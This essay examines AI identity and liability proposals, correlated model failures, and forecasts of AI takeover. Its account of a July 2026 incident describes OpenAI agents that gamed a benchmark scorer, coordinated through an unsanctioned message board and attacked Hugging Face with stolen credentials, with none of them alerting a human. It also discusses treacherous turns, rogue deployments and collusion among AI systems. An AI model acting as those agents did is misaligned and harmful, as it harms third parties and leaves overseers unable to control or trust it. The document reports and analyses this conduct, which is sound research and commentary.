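A more technical approach is meant to ensure that the trail exists. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance an ID that other parties can check. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

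One proposal defines an instance by its context window (the text the model is working from) and the user who started it. This gives some definite rules for counting. Asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. Reloading a saved conversation keeps the old ID, though this rule is tentative. A system assembled from several instances gets a new ID with links to its parts. The rules are useful for bookkeeping and don't depend on the instances' goals.

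Existing tools don't identify AI agents well. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that the access tokens agents use for online services are specific to one service and can't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses can change, and several users may share one. Names are even less reliable, because anyone can put "Claude" in a message.

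The 2025 paper also proposes *identity binding*, which links an agent or its actions to a legal person, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's name private and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a criminal investigation.

With both measures in place, the FBI would have a much better chance. Each of the seventeen copies would carry a link to the original Claude, which would lead investigators to the householder. A digital signature could show whether the unclaimed agent's ID was genuine. If it was, investigators could ask the company running that agent who had started it.

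The trail would still have gaps. The contractor's router accepted a factory password and would not have required an ID, so the GPT-7 service and MeshBoost would have to supply the records. The Qwens are a bigger problem because anyone can run an open model on their own machine, where no company can issue the ID. Chan and colleagues leave the details of that case to future work. A user could also break the link between two instances by copying text from one to the other by hand.

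A stolen ID might be worse than none, because it could lead the FBI to an innocent person who lacks the expertise to show that the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore think that IDs shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation. In one of their examples, an agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls. They accept that police might be able to trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so the IDs would mainly save time. They recommend limited experiments with IDs, especially where AI systems make large payments or contact people.

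Identifiers can provide thin identity for cooperative companies, careless users and some criminals, but they don't provide thick identity. Eighteen linked IDs show where the Claudes came from, but not whether they are like the twins who care only about themselves or the twins who share everything.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AIs would run it, but humans would own it, and a public registry would record the owners.

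Control of an A-corp would depend on a digital key. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could then spend the A-corp's money or sign its contracts. The manager could also issue tokens that let other AIs do specific things for a limited time. A bank that received a payment order would check the signature against the registry, and wouldn't need to know which AI sent the order or whether the manager had changed.

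Anything done with a valid key or token counts as the A-corp's own action. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee was acting outside his job, but an A-corp couldn't argue this about one of its AIs, because the AI would have no separate legal existence.

The householder in the story would own "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291". One Claude copy might have a token to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might be able to spend up to $100. GPT-7 could read the settings and give advice. The Qwens could look at nearby routers and take notes. If an agent used a token to set up the illegal connection, investigators could follow the signatures back to the A-corp, which would have to pay. As with a limited company, the householder would normally lose no more than his stake. A court could hold him personally liable, however, if he had ordered the break-in or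 left the A-corp without adequate funds.

This would work well for purchases and contracts, but the break-in was neither. A Qwen with permission only to take notes could still send a factory password to the contractor's router, which doesn't check tokens. Arbel and colleagues also don't count an action as the A-corp's unless it has a valid certificate. The agents most likely to cause serious harm therefore have a good reason not to sign their actions.

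Arbel and colleagues recognise that accident victims never get a chance to check anyone's credentials. They would eventually require AIs to act in public only through a registered A-corp, and require businesses to verify that they do. That would make anonymous agents less useful, since banks and shops would turn them away. But after a break-in that no A-corp has signed for, the FBI would still have to find out which AI did it. It might help to make each A-corp liable for whatever runs on the computing power it pays for, signed or not.

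### Whether money would sort AIs by their goals

The A-corp is supposed to provide thick identity without anyone having to read an AI's goals. The argument is that money and computing power help with almost any goal, so if AIs can hold them only through A-corps, an AI manager has to be careful about whom it lets into its A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues describe two Claude instances, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds the key. If it gives the Copenhagen instance full control, that instance may spend the money on a ticket to Copenhagen. So the Istanbul instance starts by granting a small permission, such as researching cars to the airport, and grants more as it gains confidence. It gives full control only to AIs that share its goals.

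Some managers will misjudge this. Their A-corps will waste money on internal conflict, lose business to better-run rivals and eventually be unable to pay for computing power. The A-corps that survive should be those in which the AIs with real authority have the same goals. A fine would then penalize a unit with coherent goals, and the AIs best able to prevent the harm would have a reason to do so.

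Arbel and colleagues answer the charge of anthropomorphism by using "want" only in a behavioural sense, as Soares does. It is harder to say whether an agent's goals last long enough for a fine to matter. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in its hacking incidents, and a Claude copy that exists for twenty minutes to test a router may have nothing to lose when the fine arrives three months later. The argument applies much better to an AI that manages a warehouse for years than to the agents in the opening story.

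The comparison with ordinary companies is also less helpful than it looks. Arbel and colleagues say that competition already forces human firms to organise themselves in this way, but plenty of profitable companies have departments that work against each other. Allison's work on governments also showed how much routine and internal bargaining can lie behind what looks like a single decision. Competition drives out firms that lose money, but a firm with muddled goals may stay profitable if it has a popular product. Even when competition does remove a badly run A-corp, it does so after the A-corp has failed and may already have hurt other people.

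This may matter less than Arbel and colleagues suppose, because a fine can deter a company even if the company has no single set of goals. The fine works if the people who could have prevented the harm lose something when it happens. The same could be true of an A-corp, which would then be convenient to sue but not necessarily a single agent.

Arbel and colleagues also consider a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to act as it likes. An A-corp could make this easier by letting the AI build up wealth. They reply that the wealth would be visible, so a court could seize it, and that AIs that profit from operating legally would have less reason to rebel. Other A-corps that benefit from a stable legal order might also help stop one that rebelled. These are reasonable advantages over a world in which AIs gather resources in secret. But selection favours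 A-corps with coherent goals, whether or not those goals are harmful, and a patient AI with harmful aims could survive that selection as easily as a harmless one.

Human ownership also complicates the promised rewards. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner may not want an A-corp's money to serve the AI's private goals, and could take the money out and close the A-corp down. An AI that expects this has little reason of its own to protect the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might instead pay successful AIs a kind of salary, letting them use some of the assets as they choose.

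The remaining objection they consider is that successful A-corps might come to control much of the economy and leave humans with little power. They answer that someone will receive the profits from automation in any case, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This works only if voters keep enough political power to impose the tax, and the objection is partly that they might not.

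Before listing these objections, Arbel and colleagues promise to deal with internal dysfunction, criminals who switch identities and catastrophic one-off harms. None of these gets a separate answer, and the last is especially hard for a limited company. Let G be what an A-corp's managers gain from some harmful act, measured in money and already out of a court's reach. Let F be the damages, A the A-corp's assets and q the chance that a court makes it pay. The threat of damages deters the act only if

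q × min(F, A) > G.

Suppose an act would gain an A-corp $50,000 and cause $2 million in harm, and the chance of having to pay for the harm is one half. If the A-corp could pay in full, its expected loss would be $1 million, and the act wouldn't be worthwhile. If it owns only $20,000, its expected loss is $10,000, and the act is worthwhile. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue the owners of an A-corp with too little capital, and are willing to drop limited liability if experience shows that it doesn't work. Both measures return liability to humans, who by Arbel and colleagues' own argument often couldn't have prevented the harm.

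An A-corp can most easily put the gain out of reach if another A-corp shares its goal. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Claude instance that wants all the instances of its model to help their users and improve the lives of farm animals. Thousands of A-corps might have managers like that. Each A-corp would be internally coherent, as the theory predicts, with its own registration number, owner and bank account. Yet the managers, like the twins, wouldn't mind which of them was punished. One A-corp could take the risk and the fine while another kept the benefit. Laws against fraudulent transfers would catch some of this, and human owners would object if their money disappeared. But the A-corp gives AIs a reason to sort themselves by goal only within each corporation, and it doesn't stop many corporations from sharing a goal.

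## When many AI agents act as one

Many AI agents can behave like a single actor without forming a corporation with a shared goal. Agents that have no common goal and have never communicated can still make the same mistake on the same day because they run on the same weights. This is a *correlated failure*, in which many instances or models go wrong together because they share weights, data or methods. Agents can also *coordinate*, which means that they exchange information and adjust their actions to one another's. The two can look alike from outside, but cutting off communication between the agents would stop coordination and would not fix a shared flaw.

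### A thousand instances of one model

Suppose a thousand firms each give the coding assistant its weekend job of moving billing records, and each instance has a 5% chance of corrupting them. An insurer that covers all the firms should expect 50 claims on average, whether or not the failures are related. How the failures are related affects how far the number of claims on a particular weekend is likely to be from 50.

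Let n be the number of instances and p the chance that any one of them fails. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two instances, so that r is 0 if one failure gives no information about another and 1 if the instances always fail or succeed together. The share of instances that fail then has a variance of

p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/n].

The number of failures is a sum of n yes-or-no results. Each result contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the sum, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes r times as much. Adding these up and dividing by n² gives the formula. As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so the formula never gives a variance below p(1 − p)r. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for AI agents that vote on an answer.

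Here are the results for the insurer, with n = 1,000 and p = 0.05. The values of r are illustrative and don't come from any measurement of coding assistants.

| Correlation r | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | about 7 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | about 23 | about 91 |
| 0.1 | 50 | about 69 | about 10 |
| 0.3 | 50 | about 120 | about 3 |

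The last column is n/[1 + (n − 1)r], the number of unrelated instances whose failure rate would vary as much. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a test of a few dozen instances, more than triples the standard deviation.

Because the number of failures can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of 120 around an average of 50 means that the outcomes are very lopsided. One simple arrangement gives exactly r = 0.3. On 70% of weekends the instances face separate risks, and about 50 fail. On the other 30%, something common to all of them, such as an update to the model, determines the result for every instance. In 95% of these cases no records are lost, but in the other 5% all thousand instances fail. The insurer therefore sees about 50 claims on 70% of weekends, none on 28.5%, and a thousand on 1.5%.

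An insurer with enough money to pay a hundred claims would have a 46% chance of getting through a year of such weekends without trouble. It would then have recorded fewer claims than expected.

### Shared mistakes across companies

Researchers call this problem *algorithmic monoculture*, after the practice of planting a single crop variety, which exposes every field to the same disease. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a scoring rule can look best to each employer or lender individually and still leave society worse off when they all adopt it, because they then make the same errors. Noisier but independent judgements could do better. Bommasani and others later hypothesised that models built from shared components will tend to fail together.

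Buying from rival companies may not solve this, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this overlap on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they chose at random. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

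Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across different companies and architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who switches between the best models may therefore gain less variety than one who switches between mediocre ones.

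Kim and colleagues also used real résumés to simulate 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections are harmless, since twenty careful human recruiters would also turn down many of the same unsuitable people. The rest are harm from shared errors, and the simulation doesn't cleanly separate the two. Earlier theoretical work by Peng and Garg found that monoculture can nonetheless help applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more power to choose where to work.

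*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the clearest estimate of how independent a group of models is. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

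By the formula in the last column of the table, those nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The corresponding figures for human annotators ranged from about 4 to almost 6 across three sets of questions. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges who agreed would almost always have been right.

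Other tests of voting had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten three-model panels that marked answers as right or wrong, and the best panel beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points.

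These results weaken but don't refute Drexler's hope that differently trained systems in opposed roles will catch each other's mistakes. Every model in these votes had the same task, and a model asked to find the flaw in another model's answer might catch an error it would have missed when answering the question itself.

### Hard questions and shared flaws

Two pupils who never copy from each other will still tend to fail the same questions, because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that much of the evidence for monoculture doesn't account for this. They reanalysed both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, but let each question have its own level of difficulty. The apparent excess correlation shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

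This doesn't establish that the models are nearly independent, because Jo and colleagues found a problem with their own correction. They had to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models almost disappeared, because any question the models failed together counted as hard. The correlation returned as they added other companies' models. If every available model shares a flaw, researchers can't use the data to tell that flaw from a hard question. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of hidden factors can make any pattern of agreement look independent.

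Kohli's study partly avoids this problem because it measured difficulty by how much the hundred human labellers disagreed. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the models' vote and the vote of unrelated judges, and at most about a third in finer-grained checks and on other questions. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a sentence can be easy for people and hard for every language model.

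The insurer hardly needs to settle this dispute, because a thousand claims cost the same whether they came from a flaw in the model or from a billing database that would have made any system fail. The dispute matters a good deal to a firm considering a second supplier, because a second model helps with the first model's flaws but not with a database that no model can handle.

Some high correlations also come from the way researchers calculate them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three companies' models to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. If two random number generators each picked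 a probability between 0 and 1, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points. Spiro's models, like Kohli's, are now old.

### Similar answers from separate runs

Instances of one model can also give similar answers when a request has no right answer. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, collected fifty answers to each of a hundred open-ended requests from several openly available models. A model's answers to the same request often read like paraphrases of one another.

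Many people blame this on the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Fortier and colleagues tried to change a model's habits at that stage and mostly failed. They trained one on the metaphor "time is a sandwich" and then asked it for a hundred metaphors about time. None used the sandwich, and 48% compared time to a river. The model began using the sandwich metaphor only after they had repeated the example five to seven times. They conclude that the preferences come from the earlier stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text, so a company that adapts an existing model may have trouble removing them.

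According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), several research groups have found that models from different families increasingly resemble one another as well. But similar wording is weak evidence that models will fail in similar ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined code that people submitted to programming contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Submissions converged on 42 as the starting value for random numbers, a joke that programmers borrowed from a Douglas Adams novel and language models seem to have reinforced. Even if all thousand coding assistants chose 42, that choice would not cause any firm to lose records. Burtch argues that code can come to look alike while the approaches behind it stay different.

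### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together on an attack nobody had asked for. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

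OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, though the benchmark's developers didn't intend this. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these impossible tasks discovered it could leave messages where other agents would see them and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

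By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

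The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out what to submit, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check the record of their work and reject an answer they hadn't earned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't check that record, so the agents could have received full marks for the answers they already had. Hundreds of agents were cooperating because of the same mistaken belief, which the board helped to spread. The agent that founded the board passed the belief to its successor along with its notes.

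### Coordinators, volunteers and one refusal

The successor was another instance with the same task and a much larger compute budget. After taking over the notes, it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. Different agents took the lead when the attack on Hugging Face began, and they sorted the others into "lanes" with separate jobs.

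The agents also developed rules that let one of them declare itself the owner of a shared resource, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file had disappeared and its owner had stopped responding. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to use it because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown during which others could veto the plan, and then put the copy in place. The owner later returned and thanked it.

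Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the others. Several projects relied on experiments that would probably ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so coordinators appointed recruiters to look for volunteers with little budget left. Many volunteers already believed that the scorer would fail them. One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead "if you accept permadeath". Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It appears to have gone ahead after a fellow agent told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others.

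At least one agent was less generous. It had been the first to propose a series of risky experiments, and it prepared its own experiment as its run was ending. It then estimated the danger to its task, decided the benefit was too small, and removed what it had set up.

The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another found its files overwritten after telling everyone to leave them alone, and blamed a peer it considered either reckless or hostile. On 13 July an agent admitted to accidentally posting under another's name and setting off an unwanted reaction. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

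Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part at all, because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board for permission to email a real researcher, a peer vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The same peer had apparently found the first working Hugging Face credentials.

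No agent alerted a human. A search of the records found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

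### How far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They couldn't read all of this, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise it. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Counts, such as the number of messages, are more reliable than the descriptions of what particular agents did, but those descriptions make the board look most like an organisation.

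OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI also set the period they could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested. The investigators took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth an estimated $400,000. They acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their findings.

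The records also come almost entirely from agents that found the board, including some that only read it, so they contain little about agents that never found it.

### Was the board a group agent?

Taken as a group, the agents on the board come close to meeting List's conditions for agency, which require a picture of how things are, an aim, and a capacity to act on both. Their messages and files held a common picture of the evaluation, which the agents corrected. When one predicted that their machines would restart at a particular time, others soon pointed out that the prediction had been wrong. The agents also shared an aim, a general method of getting a passing score, which outlasted the agent that first pursued it. Hundreds of agents acted on this shared picture and aim.

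The agents look less like a group agent if one asks how they made decisions. Fourie describes the philosopher Peter French's argument that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules that turn many people's intentions into one corporate decision. The agents' board had owners, holds and vetoes, but apparently no settled rule about which agent could overrule another. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and only 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully. If the figures are roughly right, most agents joined for reasons of their own that happened to coincide.

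Manuel Velasquez would deny that there was a group agent. He argued that a corporation may shape its members' intentions and carry them out, but that its actions always originate in a member. The same is true of the board, where every message had a sender and a particular instance took each step of the attack. Velasquez later argued that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense because they have no conscious mind. That argument doesn't transfer well to AI. Nobody has shown that the instances are conscious, so their intentions may be only "as-if" too, which would remove the contrast between member and group. His original objection still applies, because it requires only that actions originate in members.

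List answers that the social sciences couldn't make sense of what firms and courts do without treating them as agents. The best evidence that the board must be treated the same way is that some agents ruined their own runs, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. But a disposition in each member to help its peers explains this just as well, and the agents' written reasoning often shows such a disposition. The recruiters' behaviour also supports Velasquez's view, since they looked for agents with little left to lose. That would have been pointless if the members had cared only about the group.

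The board therefore included both of Arbel and colleagues' kinds of twins. Some agents didn't mind which of them succeeded, and others put their own task first when it was at risk. Calling the board one agent would have helped an observer predict what it would work on next, but would have helped much less in predicting which instance would volunteer, stall or refuse. Allison's model of officials bargaining from different positions fits the board better than his model of a single rational actor.

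### Why the agents worked together

Shared weights are the most obvious explanation, since about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the agents OpenAI launched ran on that model. If it was also about 95%, agents running on the research model were no more likely to join than those running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Identical weights weren't necessary, since some of the agents that joined ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, although two models from one company may share much of their training. Identical weights weren't sufficient either, since no more than 6% of the agents used the board if OpenAI launched at least 20,000.

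A shared objective explains more of the detail. Thousands of agents may have had impossible tasks, and a general method of cheating would have helped all of them. Agents lost very little by sharing a discovery, because one agent's pass didn't prevent another's. Such shared objectives are common when a company runs many copies of a model, because it usually gives them similar work and scores them in the same way.

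The agents also needed a way to communicate. Without one, the agents with impossible tasks could have looked separately for ways to cheat, and their failures would have been correlated but uncoordinated. The timing shows the effect of the channel they used. When one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face on the morning of 11 July, only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share then rose rapidly to over 90%. This fits Barnett's view that copies with the same weights don't automatically act together, since these copies began to do so after they found a way to communicate.

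Training may have contributed too. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated a stranger's request as a legitimate instruction. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Training may have rewarded the agents that did so, but the agreed scope of the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

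Separating these causes would take experiments. A researcher could give the same agents a message board and only solvable tasks, mix in models from other companies, or use a version of the model that had never trained with partners. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's hacking runs with altered evidence, it found that its first explanation was wrong. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try anything similar with the research model behind most of the attack because they didn't have access to it, and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't either.

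## Which forecasts of lost control need a single AI actor

Hugging Face eventually shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do. Forecasts of it often describe "AI" taking over from "humanity", as if there were one actor on each side. The usual argument for these forecasts has five premises, two of which assume that the AI systems act as one.

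1. Developers build AI systems that outperform people at most of the work that gives people power, such as research, business, persuasion and war.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. These goals outlast any one task, so the systems gain by gathering resources and staying switched on.
4. The systems with such goals form one side, because one of them outweighs all the rest or because many act together. *(Assumes unity.)*
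5. Nobody else, including other AI systems, can stop that side. *(Assumes unity.)*

The first three premises could be true of unconnected systems. Suppose ten thousand systems each have a different unwanted goal. They would compete for the same money and computing power, and one that tried to seize a data centre would threaten the others' plans. Such a world could be dangerous, but people might be able to use some of the systems against others. Premise 4 excludes this possibility. Premise 5 depends on premise 4, because it holds only if the remaining AI systems are unwilling to help people or too weak to do so.

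### One system far ahead

Nick Bostrom uses *singleton* for a world with a single decision-maker at the top that nobody can successfully challenge. A world government or a single AI system could fill that role. In the usual scenario, a company's AI system becomes good at AI research, improves too fast for rivals to keep up, and gains a decisive lead.

Yudkowsky and Soares's recent book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for expecting disaster from such a system. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a critical blog post, briefly summarizes the book's argument: people can treat advanced AI as though it had desires, its needs will be incompatible with humanity's, and it will be able to kill everyone.

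How much a lead is worth depends on the speed of progress. Let L be the time by which rivals lag behind, and D the time in which the leader doubles its ability on some measure, such as research output. If the rivals follow the same path later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D).

A six-month lead could be an ordinary commercial advantage or a decisive one, depending on how fast the leader's ability grows. A leader six months ahead is twice as able as its rivals if its ability doubles every six months, and about 8,000 times as able if it doubles every two weeks.

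The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could get this far ahead, because innovation is rarely "lumpy". Progress usually comes in many small advances rather than one huge advance that a single team keeps to itself. His Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?* compares the fear of a few all-powerful AI systems to Marx and Engels's prediction that each industry would fall to a monopolist. Hanson says most scholars today don't expect even unregulated firms to become that large, because a firm tends to make what needs tight coordination with its main business and buy the rest.

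Hanson quotes some critics of Drexler's services model who expect AI to consist of fewer, larger systems than the model describes. Rohin Shah thought that a single system trained for a whole job would beat a collection of separate parts at most tasks. Another critic argued that merging services with similar faculties would make them more efficient. The spread of general-purpose models fits these replies, but it doesn't produce a singleton, because three companies can each have a general-purpose model of about equal ability without any one of them leading.

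The concentration of computing power is a bigger problem for Hanson's argument. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the investigators of the July attack, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will own most of the world's computing power from 2028. Two companies would be far fewer than the crowded market that Hanson's argument suggests. Patel also says that the best model then available to the public had been in use inside its company for about six months. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how large any company's lead is.

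*Computers Don't Want* makes a different objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares's book "substitutes metaphor for mechanism" when it treats a program that follows instructions as an agent. This isn't decisive, because for forecasting it is enough that treating the program as if it had a goal helps to predict its behaviour. But Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast also requires the goal to last and to conflict with people's interests, and a program's complexity isn't evidence of either.

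Even a single leading AI would probably run as a great many instances. If those instances came into conflict, the lead would matter much less, so this version of the forecast already includes a small part of the next.

### Many systems on the same side

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems no more capable than people could still defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. No system would need a lead over the others. Developers could easily produce many such systems because software can be copied. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of instances.

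The systems would need compatible aims, though not identical ones, and usually some way to communicate. Companies are already building standard ways for agents to exchange messages and divide up work, for ordinary commercial reasons. Some systems can coordinate without communicating. Pricing programs, for example, can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market.

The hardest requirement is that AI agents have a reason to side with each other rather than with their users. Suppose one agent negotiates a lease for a landlord and another for the tenant. Both agents might do better with less human supervision. But each can also help its user by exposing the other's tricks, and its training has probably rewarded it for helping its user.

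Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents into three types, only one of which supports the idea that AIs would make common cause. *Miscoordination* means that agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In one experiment, they trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, so that one moved right and the other left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. *Conflict* means that agents with different goals reach one outcome when another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even groups of the most advanced model sustained the resource in only 54% of runs.

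*Collusion* is cooperation where people wanted competition, and it is the type Karnofsky's argument depends on. Miscoordination and conflict would make a joint takeover harder, though they can still block an ambulance or empty a fishery. The models in both experiments are old, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict or collusion, which may get worse as agents become more capable.

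### Cotra's reading of the July attack

Ajeya Cotra thinks the motives the OpenAI agents showed in July 2026 were significantly closer to an AI takeover than anything seen six months earlier. Older cheating typically lasted minutes, as when an agent edited the tests its code had to pass. The July agents worked on plans that might have taken weeks. They looked for internet access and other resources without knowing exactly how these might be useful later. Some also risked their own tasks to get information for the others, and Cotra thinks the projects would have made much less progress without that.

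She is most concerned about a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on a company's computers that no human started or monitors. If agents can't already set one up, she thinks they probably will be able to within six months unless companies greatly improve their security. Such a group could recruit each new model when the company finished training it, or tamper with the model's training data.

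Patel had expected conspiracies among AI systems to collapse because one informer would be enough to expose them. Suppose each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had an independent 0.5% chance of alerting a human. The chance that all of them would stay silent is then about 0.2% (0.995^1200), so his expectation was reasonable. But none of them alerted anyone, which means that either each agent's chance was far smaller or their decisions weren't independent. Patel now favours the second explanation, because most of the agents ran on the same model with similar instructions. He suggests using models with separate origins, which might be more willing to inform on each other. Cotra doubts that openly available models could keep the most advanced ones in check, because the open models would be much less capable.

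Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, concludes, much as Cotra does, that AI systems may be both better at coordinating than people and much faster. Others do not think the incident shows this. Rao, in *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident*, describes a split between people who see an early machine civilisation and security experts who see badly isolated software, exposed passwords and excessive privileges. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, agrees with the security experts. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says basic engineering could have prevented the attack, and that talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also calls the incident a systems problem more than a problem with the agents' aims.

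Khlaaf may well be right about the engineering, but that is reassuring only if companies fix it. Her point about intent matters less for a forecast. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing the agents to a virus, which can act in complex and coordinated ways without loyalty or fear. The comparison is fair, but a virus can still do a great deal of harm.

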